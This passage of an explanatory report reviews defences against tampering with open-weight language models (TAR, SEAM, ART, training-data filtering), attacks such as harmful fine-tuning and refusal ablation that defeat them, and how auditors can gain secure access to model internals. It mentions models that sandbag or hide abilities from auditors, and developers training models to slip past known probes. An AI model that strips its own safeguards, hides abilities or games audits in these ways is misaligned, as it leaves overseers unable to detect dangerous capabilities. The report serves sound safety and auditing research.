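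$$\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_2\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{TR}}$ is high if the simulated attack succeeds, $L_{\text{retain}}$ penalises changes in how the model handles harmless text, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between them. Calculating exactly how each weight affects the outcome would mean tracing its influence through every step of the simulated attack. The researchers avoided this by treating the attack as a fixed change added to the weights.

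The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ was crucial. At first, the researchers rewarded the model for making the attacker's errors as large as possible. The model learned to produce enormous errors in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker quickly recovered. The model resisted attacks much better when they rewarded it for spreading its probabilities widely over the possible next tokens after an attack.

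They then tested the model against up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, including many they had not used in training. The questions had four options, so guessing would score 25%. RMU, in the table, is an earlier method for suppressing knowledge.

| Accuracy | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted subject, no defence | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| Restricted subject, RMU, after tampering | 64.9% | 46.0% | 42.2% |
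| Restricted subject, TAR, before tampering | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| Restricted subject, TAR, after tampering | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Other subjects, no defence | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| Other subjects, TAR | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

TAR kept accuracy on the restricted subjects fairly close to guessing, which no earlier method had done. However, it lowered accuracy on everything else by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was also less effective against some kinds of fine-tuning that differed from the simulated ones.

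A version of TAR that protected refusals did less well. After tampering, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

#### SEAM

SEAM, from Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, lets harmful fine-tuning go ahead but makes it ruin the model. Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and $g_o$ the gradient on ordinary ones. A small step of harmful fine-tuning, of size $\eta$, changes the ordinary loss by about

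$$-\eta\; g_h\cdot g_o = -\eta\,\|g_h\|\,\|g_o\|\cos\phi$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the gradients. If they are at right angles, the step has almost no effect on ordinary ability. If they point in opposite directions, $\cos\phi$ is −1, and every improvement at harmful tasks makes the model worse at ordinary ones. With both gradients of length 2 and $\eta = 0.01$, the ordinary loss rises by 0.04 at each step.

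SEAM trains the model to bring $\cos\phi$ towards −1. Doing this exactly would require the second derivatives of the loss, one for every pair of weights, and a model with 7 billion weights has far too many pairs. Wang and colleagues estimate the effect by recalculating both gradients at slightly shifted weights. They also add two terms to the loss. One makes the model worse at producing harmful answers, so that an attacker needs more training steps and damages the model more, and the other trains it to refuse harmful requests.

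In one test, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B with SEAM on seven categories of harm, then fine-tuned it on harmful examples from other categories. An undefended model ended with a harmfulness score of 77.5% and kept nearly all its general ability. Under the most intensive fine-tuning, the SEAM model's harmfulness score fell to zero, and its general score fell from 50.9% to 26.6%, which is close to guessing on some of the tests. When fine-tuned on harmless data instead, the SEAM model was still useful for legitimate work. It scored 94.4% on classifying film reviews, against 94.0% for the undefended model, and 17.3% on school mathematics, against 18.8%.

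Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its general ability stays above 30%. By that standard, the mildest fine-tuning in this test narrowly compromised the defended model, with harmfulness at 11.7% and general ability at 49.7%, though harmfulness reached 27.1% in the undefended model. The researchers also leave open whether an attacker could avoid the trap by designing fine-tuning that preserves the model's general ability.

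Self-destruction is a limited deterrent. Wang and colleagues found a ruined model extremely hard to repair, but an attacker who ruins one copy can go back to the original file and try something else.

### What other researchers found

Developers of these defences have often reported better results than outsiders could reproduce. Casper and colleagues note that developers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best defences tested by other groups withstood only several hundred steps. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* had already cautioned in 2024 against relying too heavily on these defences.

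Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences, and searched for the most damaging settings for each of nine kinds of tampering. Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 while keeping at least 90% of its ability. The published TAR model's highest harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than that of an undefended Llama 3 8B. However, its accuracy on a test of general ability was about 18% before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Poorly formatted answers accounted for 8 points of that loss, and wrong answers for the rest.

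The researchers also rebuilt seven defences and applied them to three models. None reliably withstood full-strength fine-tuning. Some did better in a much weaker test, in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. After the researchers tuned its settings, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score in that test from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences might protect a company that accidentally includes a few harmful examples in its fine-tuning data, even if they wouldn't stop a determined attacker. SEAM's results support this. When a fifth of the examples were harmful, the model defended with SEAM had a harmfulness score of 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model.

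#### Simpler changes

TAR and SEAM both assume that an attacker will fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) tested them against two well-known methods that involve no training, one of which is refusal ablation. Before tampering, the defended models nearly always refused harmful requests. On one standard set of these requests, tampering raised the share that Llama 3.1 8B answered from 2% to 73% with SEAM and from 5% to 26% with TAR.

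Since these methods add no knowledge, the defences must have made the harmful knowledge harder to reach through fine-tuning without removing it.

The percentages somewhat overstate the methods' strength, because Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of 96 variants worked. With a single variant chosen beforehand, the figure was still 58% for SEAM but only 6% for TAR, hardly above where it started. Some of TAR's advantage may reflect a weaker model, since its general knowledge score was 47.4%, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model and 63.0% for SEAM. Kuo and colleagues also trained their own versions of both defences to protect refusals, so their results are weaker evidence about the version of TAR that restricts knowledge of weapons, which had done better in the original study.

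*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* similarly argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete standard, because people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights.

Kuo and colleagues propose another defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART); "abliteration" is a common word for ablating refusal. ART works much like TAR, but simulates ablation instead of fine-tuning. At each step, the training ablates refusal, then adjusts the original weights so that the ablated model gets worse at producing harmful answers. Developers can combine ART with other defences. On the small model Gemma 3 1B, ART alone cut the success rate of ablation from 93% to 49%, but raised the share of harmless requests the model refused from zero to 11%.

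For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers combined ART with TAR to defend against both fine-tuning and ablation. The model still complied with 43% of harmful requests after fine-tuning and 67% after ablation, although the combination was relatively robust compared with the other defences they tried. Adding a defence for each known method also doesn't protect against methods that nobody has simulated. Casper and colleagues list several kinds of modification, such as merging or compressing models, that researchers had not tested adversarially against tamper-resistant training.

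### Leaving dangerous material out

If a model never learns something, an attacker has to teach it rather than uncover it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered text and removed documents related to biological weapons from the training data for the others.

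The filtering had two steps. A program first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and approved any document with fewer than two of them. This step cleared more than 90% of the text using little computing. A small classifier, trained on documents labelled by experts, could then separate the worrying documents from ordinary biology. The stronger version of the filter skipped the classifier and discarded everything the blocklist had caught, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. The weaker version did the same in that stage but used the classifier in the final stage, when models train on more specialised text. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

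Choosing the longest answer every time scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice test of related biology, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no apparent loss of general knowledge or reasoning.

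The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the relevant scientific literature for up to 10,000 steps. The models resisted substantially throughout, more than ten times as much as models with the best earlier defences. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly defeated circuit breaking, another defence, which scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text.

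By contrast, OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss's training data made no noticeable difference. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of filtering matter, but that developers publish too little about their filters to compare them properly. The kind of material being filtered probably matters too. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Hacking may be a difficult case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

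Teaching a model falsehoods about a subject worked no better than leaving the subject out of its training data. When the researchers also trained the filtered models on documents full of deliberate biological errors, the models' scores often went up, perhaps because the documents still taught them how biology questions tend to work.

#### Information in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody puts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Models that also had circuit breaking resisted answering even with the abstract, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with information in the prompt.

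How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the information. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can search for a document could read it without a model's help. But experts search better than novices because they know what to look for and can recognise a good answer, and a model that knows the subject may have the same advantage over a filtered one. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models, so it is unclear how much protection filtering gives once a model can search the web.

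This weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train a model without the dangerous material and supply that material in the prompt only to customers it trusts, such as vaccine researchers.

### What 10,000 steps costs

Ten thousand steps is a small amount of training. The 305 million tokens used are about 0.06% of the 550 billion in the model's original training. Each fine-tuning run took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. If each processor rents for $3 an hour, a run costs about $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more.

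Casper and colleagues think data may be the larger obstacle. Their fine-tuning text came from a project that spent over $200,000 on its data and test questions, and that text is only a fairly harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge. Assembling real weapons data could take considerable expertise. But nobody has established how good the data would have to be, and other AI models might help to produce it. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) cites work suggesting that even answers from models with safeguards could be used as training data. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether any of this amounts to a meaningful barrier.

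The 10,000-step result also comes from the team that built the models, and TamperBench did not test filtering. The models were small, had not been trained as chatbots, and performed well below other models of their size. A larger model might work out missing facts from the harmless science left in its training data, or need fewer examples to learn them later. If so, filters would have to become stricter as models improve.

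### Resistance and auditing

Auditors also fine-tune models, as the blue team did to restore Cedar's hidden ability in the sandbagging game. A defence that blocks an attacker's fine-tuning might block the auditor's too, and the auditor could then mistake a hidden ability for a missing one.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a model has a certain dangerous ability and that it doesn't. If the ability is there, fine-tuning reveals it with probability $r$, and if it is absent, fine-tuning reveals nothing. When the auditor's fine-tuning finds nothing, the probability that the model has the ability anyway is

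$$\frac{0.5\,(1-r)}{0.5\,(1-r)+0.5} = \frac{1-r}{2-r}$$

With $r$ at 0.9, this is about 9%, which is fairly reassuring. If tamper-resistant training cuts $r$ to 0.2, the figure rises to 44%, and the auditor has learned almost nothing.

This conflict is an inference from how the defences work, not the result of an experiment with auditors, though some evidence on tampering bears on it indirectly. O'Brien and colleagues cite several earlier papers arguing that withstanding many kinds of tampering is strong evidence that a model lacks an ability altogether. Kuo and colleagues' results show why the tampering has to be varied. SEAM resisted fine-tuning, but simple methods brought out the knowledge it still had, so an auditor who had tried only fine-tuning could have wrongly concluded that the model lacked that knowledge.

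SEAM left harmless fine-tuning almost unaffected, so it may not hinder an auditor looking for flattery or a secret loyalty. Tamper resistance should interfere with audits most in the subjects the developer chose to protect, where hidden abilities would also matter most. Even there, an auditor might recognise SEAM from the way the model collapses. TAR would be harder to notice, because a model that resists learning looks much like one that learns slowly.

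A developer that knew which kinds of fine-tuning an evaluator used could also exploit the conflict by training its model to resist them. Goldwasser and colleagues describe networks that gradient descent never changes, which are an extreme version of the same problem.

The simplest remedy is for the developer to give auditors both the released model and the version from before the tamper-resistant training. Auditors could fine-tune the earlier version to find out what knowledge it contains, then use several unrelated methods to check how much of that knowledge people could recover from the released one. They would need evidence that the two versions are related, which hashes and saved checkpoints can help provide.

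Filtering should cause auditors less trouble. If it has worked, fine-tuning reveals no hidden ability because the model has none, and the auditor correctly concludes that the ability is absent. The auditor would still have to test the model with the missing information in its prompt, since users can supply it too.

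## Who should get access to internals, and how can it be kept secure?

Auditors can usually find out how a system has treated people without looking inside it. They have a good case for access to internals when they are looking for hidden abilities or rare failures, and a developer can give that access while keeping the weights on its own servers. Developers of the leading closed models have rarely done so. They have let outside evaluators read confidential documents, interview staff and query unreleased models, but published accounts contain little evidence that outsiders have worked with these models' activations or weights.

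### The argument over black-box audits

No auditor can try more than a tiny share of the possible prompts. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box auditors therefore have to guess which prompts matter and tend to miss backdoors and unusual failures. A developer that knows the test questions can train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Black-box auditors also can't examine a model separately from the filters around it, and the model's explanation of an answer may have little to do with how it produced that answer.

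Gradients make the search for failures far more efficient. They also uncover failures that no human tester would think to look for, such as strings of apparent gibberish that make a model misbehave. But Casper and colleagues mention that researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running a gradient search on an open-weight model, then trying the resulting attacks on the closed ones. An auditor without access to a closed model's internals can therefore get some of the benefit of gradients, but can't use this method to find flaws that only the closed model has.

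*Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on Cathy O'Neil's blog mathbabe, rejects the whole list of objections to black-box auditing. O'Neil's company audits algorithms for private firms and regulators, and its auditors use all the historical data they can get on how a system treated actual people instead of guessing at inputs. She thinks an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, such as an algorithm treating black patients badly, and that engineers can then find out why. She wouldn't want one person to do both jobs, because an auditor who is also paid for repairs has a reason to find repairable problems. She doesn't care how the system reasons as long as it consistently passes a battery of discrimination tests.

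Her method suits systems that make the same kind of decision about many people. Suppose a bank's model has approved 60% of 10,000 applicants from one group and 57% of 10,000 similar applicants from another. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60\times 0.40}{10{,}000}+\frac{0.57\times 0.43}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.007$$

or 0.7 percentage points, so chance would hardly ever produce a gap of 3 points. The auditor can show that the bank has a problem without seeing a single weight.

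A model that nobody has used yet has no such history, and some failures are too serious to wait for. If a model fails on a share $p$ of requests, the chance that $n$ independent test requests include no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

An auditor who runs 10,000 tests without a failure still can't rule out a failure rate of 0.03%, or 3,000 failures a day at 10 million daily requests. Even that limit holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model doesn't behave better when it detects a test. Historical data might not reveal Snoogle's loan backdoor either, since a few hundred improper approvals could easily go unnoticed in a comparison of large groups.

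The blind tests since 2024 support Casper and colleagues' conclusion better than they support some of the reasons for it. The best tools in AuditBench used no internals, although interpretability tools were expected to be one of the main benefits of white-box access. Auditors got their strongest results by fine-tuning a suspected sandbagging model on correct answers and by searching a model's training data. With current tools, an auditor who can get only one or two more kinds of access should probably ask for fine-tuning access and training data before activations.

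Auditors still need black-box tests when they have deeper access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats these tests as the minimum for an informative audit, because they provide concrete evidence about the specific system being audited, and treats stronger access as dependent on the context. That seems right, since an auditor who examined only the stored weights would miss the instructions, filters and steering that an operator adds.

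Developers have their own reasons to prefer black-box audits. While lobbying over the draft EU AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

### What a thief would need

The main worry is that deeper access might help somebody steal the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), from the US research organisation RAND, sets out five levels of security, each defined by the strongest attackers it should usually stop.

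| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hackers | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
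| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights and will look for the least protected one. If a developer at security level 4 gives the weights to an auditor at level 2, a criminal gang with ten people, several months and $1 million might steal them from the auditor, although it should fail to steal them from the developer. Nevo and colleagues advise developers to keep all copies on a few closely guarded systems and to reduce the number of people who can access them.

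Attackers have targeted evaluators. *Update on Security at METR* (2026) describes two incidents at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. In March, attackers stole a key for running public models and used up a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive in either case, but it treated both as near misses and increased its security spending. The incidents would have been much more worrying if METR had held a copy of a leading model's weights.

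The size of the weights helps to protect them as long as they stay with the developer. A model with 530 billion weights takes up about a terabyte. If the developer lets an auditor take out at most 100 megabytes of results a day, copying all the weights would take 10,000 days, or about 27 years. Copying them would still take about seven years if they were compressed to a quarter of their size.

### Four ways to provide access

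| Arrangement | What the auditor can do | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer's premises | Anything the developer permits on its own machines, up to full white-box work | What auditors remember, or manage to carry out |
| Restricted research interface | The measurements, interventions and fine-tuning that the interface supports | Design details; in bulk, enough results to reconstruct weights |
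| Secure computing | Programs that both sides have agreed on | Whatever the agreed output reveals; more if the hardware or software has a flaw |
| Open release | Everything the weights allow, but often without the training data | The weights themselves, permanently |

#### Working on the developer's premises

Inspectors in other fields routinely work at the sites they inspect. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, to visit nuclear facilities. Financial auditors see their clients' secrets, but contracts require them to keep these confidential, and US law also has rules against conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues think similar rules could make AI auditors about as unlikely to leak a developer's secrets as its own employees are. Employees may even be the larger risk, because developers regularly recruit one another's researchers.

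Charnock and colleagues add practical measures from other industries, including accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what an auditor's task requires, and logs of every file opened. These measures don't stop auditors from remembering what they learn, so an evaluator who visits several AI companies could carry know-how from one to another without meaning to.

In two three-week trials, outside testers found security weaknesses that AI companies had missed, though the companies had every reason to look for them. According to METR's published list of projects, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had done the same at OpenAI,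 with similar results. Both trials tested the software around the models, not the models' internals.

#### A restricted research interface

With an interface like the research service that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built, auditors can work from anywhere while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

Keeping the weights on the server isn't enough, because detailed results can reveal them. If an auditor sees that an activation of 2 contributes 0.6 to the next step, then the weight between them must be 0.3. The same reasoning works for a whole matrix. Let the columns of $X$ be the activations that enter one linear step for many different tokens, and the columns of $Y$ the results. Then

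$$Y = WX \quad\Rightarrow\quad W = YX^{-1}$$

An auditor could in principle reconstruct the matrix for a step with 8,192 inputs from 8,192 tokens of varied text, about the length of a long magazine article, though rounding errors would make the result less exact. The auditor would have to take out at least as many numbers as the matrix contains, so a daily limit on results slows reconstruction as much as it slows direct copying.

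Evaluators can learn some details of a model with far less access. A model computes its raw scores for all possible next tokens by multiplying its last list of activations by one fixed matrix. Across any number of prompts, the scores can vary in only as many independent ways as that list has entries, so counting those ways reveals the length of the list, which is the model's width. Charnock and colleagues mention that evaluators with access to log probabilities could learn trade secrets this way.

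A daily limit also affects honest auditors. For every token, Llama 3.3 70B computes 8,192 activations at each of its 80 layers, or about 1.3 megabytes at two bytes per activation. A 10,000-token conversation produces 13 gigabytes of activations, which would take more than four months to transfer at 100 megabytes a day. A probe that runs on the developer's server and returns one number per token would send only about 20 kilobytes for the same conversation. Tight limits therefore suit auditors who already know what to measure, but they slow open-ended exploration unless auditors can store and study the activations on the developer's machines.

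Casper and colleagues also describe a proposal to give auditors complete access to a mock model and mock data. The auditors develop their tests on the mock versions, and the developer runs the finished tests on the real model and data. This would work well for checking that fine-tuning code runs, but less well for interpretability, since a sparse autoencoder trained on the mock model would be useless on another model's activations. Developers also need a way to object to particular requests, and a third party needs to settle any disputes.

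A malicious evaluator with fine-tuning access could plan a cyberattack using a version of the model without refusals, or could leak what the tests revealed about weaknesses in the developer's filters. Logging what auditors do would help more against this kind of misuse than against leaks.

#### Computing on secrets

Auditors also need to keep their tests secret, because a developer that sees the questions can train the model to pass them, and questions about biological weapons may themselves be dangerous. Both sides can use a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The developer supplies encrypted weights, the auditor supplies encrypted tests, and the enclave releases only the result that both have agreed to release. It can also produce a signed statement of which program it is running, so that each side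 can check that it is the right one.

Charnock and colleagues think tools such as enclaves probably have to become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before evaluators can rely on them widely. For example, enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. They also suit fixed tests better than investigations in which evaluators choose each question based on the previous result.

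Cryptography can do part of this work without trusted hardware. In Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), the company and several outside cryptographers presented FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced an answer. The provider first publishes a commitment $C$, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, it then proves that it knows weights $W$ for which

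$$C = \mathrm{Commit}(W) \quad\text{and}\quad y = M(W, x)$$

where $M$ stands for running the model. The proof reveals nothing else about $W$.

The prototype works, but Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives its overhead as 70 to 95 times. If a proof costs 80 times as much as an answer, proving every answer would be too expensive for most products, but proving one in a thousand, chosen at random afterwards, would add only 8% to the provider's costs.

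A proof of this kind doesn't show whether a model is safe, but it would be useful together with an audit. An auditor who had examined the weights behind $C$ could later check that a live product was using them. The proof would also make it hard to secretly apply a steering vector like those planned for Claude Fable 5, since the altered answer wouldn't be what the committed model computes.

#### Open release

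Publishing the weights gives every researcher white-box access without an application or the developer's permission, but it doesn't provide everything an auditor wants. Many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). In Anthropic's blind test, the only team that failed was also the only one without the training data.

Releasing weights openly gives them to everyone, not just auditors, and nobody can recall them. Licences don't help much. Meta's terms forbade military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes anyway. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, proposes stricter conditions for more capable models and suggests that developers might eventually release some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. This would require trusting every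 recipient's security for as long as the weights are dangerous, so for the most capable models, access through an interface looks like the better compromise.

Open release is most useful to auditors when the model adds little danger to what is already available. Auditors can then develop their methods on the open model and ask for deeper access to closed models only when they know how they would use that access. This is worthwhile because open models are close enough to closed ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put the best open-weight model about three months behind the best public closed ones.

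### What outside evaluators have received

Outside evaluators have mostly had black-box access and little time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its 2025 release. Even 160 working hours weren't enough for the blue team in the sandbagging game.

METR's work for Anthropic shows how access to information has grown. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its risk report, along with other material. METR acknowledged that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models'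 raw written reasoning.

METR has criticised the companies even though it depends on their goodwill. In a May 2026 review, METR judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. Among other things, METR objected that the report relied on a survey too small and too coarse to provide much evidence.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The company said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does and to hold no equity in it. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment, space in Anthropic's offices and access to internal tools, while Anthropic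 kept the right to require some redactions. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

#### The November 2026 assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed product of this access so far. It assesses how much faster Anthropic is improving its models and how much of the speed-up comes from AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, together doing the work of about 2.5 full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

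METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as high.

Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, arguing that it could help other developers move faster. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes METR as saying that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the material was commercially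 sensitive.

The benchmark analysis METR published isn't enough to settle the matter. Its main estimate is that scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Readers who don't trust METR's reading of the hidden evidence therefore can't tell whether the rate has barely increased or nearly tripled.

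Even so, the public learned that Anthropic was less sure in private than in public about how much AI was speeding up its research. In its public report in August, Anthropic had said that the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and Anthropic called a figure above 2 plausible, although it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Nobody could have established this from the public report or by questioning a model.

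#### Internals remain out of reach

None of this work is described as involving activations, gradients or weights. Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models for the November assessment. The pilot with four companies included access to raw reasoning, which is valuable but is still model output. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside access to internals was "currently highly limited" and at developers' discretion, and the reviews published since then give little reason to revise that assessment.

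Six people with company laptops and internal tools could presumably examine a model's activations if Anthropic let them. The findings about model internals in Anthropic's system cards would be a good place to start, because outsiders currently have to take the company's word for them. For example, an evaluator could repeat a few of the steering experiments with new control vectors and publish the result without revealing anything about the weights.

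### What European law requires

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose AI model to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel, or to check compliance with the Act when the developer's documents aren't enough to judge it. Under Article 92, the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights or activations, but this wording looks broad enough to cover them. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026.

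The Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, covers evaluators they bring in themselves. It calls for "appropriate" access to the model, information about it, and enough time. According to Charnock and colleagues, appropriate can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, and the Code doesn't define any of these. AEF-1, a separate standard for evaluators, is hardly more specific, since it requires "sufficient" technical access for the assessment.

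Charnock and colleagues suggest interpreting "best practice" as black-box access with minimal information, which might be enough for a minor update. They interpret "state of the art" as grey-box access with substantial information, for a model with much greater abilities than its predecessor. "More innovative" would mean white-box access with comprehensive information, for cases where the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation. This is reasonable, but it is only a proposal, and it places access to internals beyond the current state of the art, so a signatory could easily conclude that the Code doesn't require it.

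### Proposals in the United States

AI companies in the United States have so far made voluntary promises about outside evaluators. Signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

Some members of Congress want to go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals, none of them law, that would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei also calls for a law that puts evaluators inside the leading laboratories, along with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to stop risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called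 Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

Sacks has a point about costs, because a company worth over a trillion dollars can host a few evaluators more easily than a start-up can. A law could reduce the problem by applying only to the most capable models. The better reason for caution is that evaluators working inside a company may still see only documents. If lawmakers want outsiders to check for sandbagging or hidden aims, they should specify which operations evaluators can perform, such as fine-tuning and comparing checkpoints, and who decides what evaluators may publish. If the company could redact a government evaluator's evidence, the public would be in much the same position as METR's readers.

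### Publishing tools and findings

Researchers who find a new way to read or change internals also have to decide whom to tell. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan's *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023) considers the worry that such findings may advance models' capabilities faster than their safety. Interpretability findings have contributed to capabilities on a small scale. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) presented a new language model design, and one of the tasks that guided it was based on induction heads, components that interpretability researchers had found continue patterns from earlier in a text.

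The other worry is that attackers will use what researchers publish. Finding the refusal direction, for example, helps people both study refusal and remove it. Arditi and colleagues published this finding in 2024, but the number of new altered models jumped only after somebody released a program in late 2025 that automated the work. This timing suggests that convenient software matters more than the finding itself. Researchers who publish a dual-use finding can therefore avoid some of the harm by not releasing polished tools with it, although others may soon build them.

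Publication clearly helps defence. Kuo and colleagues could design a defence against refusal ablation because the method was public. Independent checks also depend on publication. Altaf could compare OLMo 2's checkpoints because its developer had published them. The researchers who tried singular value decomposition on the AuditBench models needed both the models and the answers. If developers had kept their interpretability tools private, outsiders would have had only the developers' own reports of success.

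Auditors have a good reason to withhold some details. A developer that knows which probe an auditor will use can train its model until the probe finds nothing, even if the behaviour remains. Just as examiners publish the syllabus but not the exam paper, an auditor could publish its method, with evidence of how well it works, and keep the particular probes and test prompts secret.

Hobbhahn and Chan recommend judging each finding by how much it helps safety compared with capabilities. Researchers would first share the riskiest work with a few trusted people, and publish the rest widely. Anthropic acted roughly in line with this advice in November 2026, when it published the code for FlashProve in the same week that it redacted METR's evidence about the pace of its research. But the company decided for itself which information was too dangerous to share, and that information was also commercially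 valuable. An independent reviewer with access to the redacted material could at least say whether each redaction was necessary.
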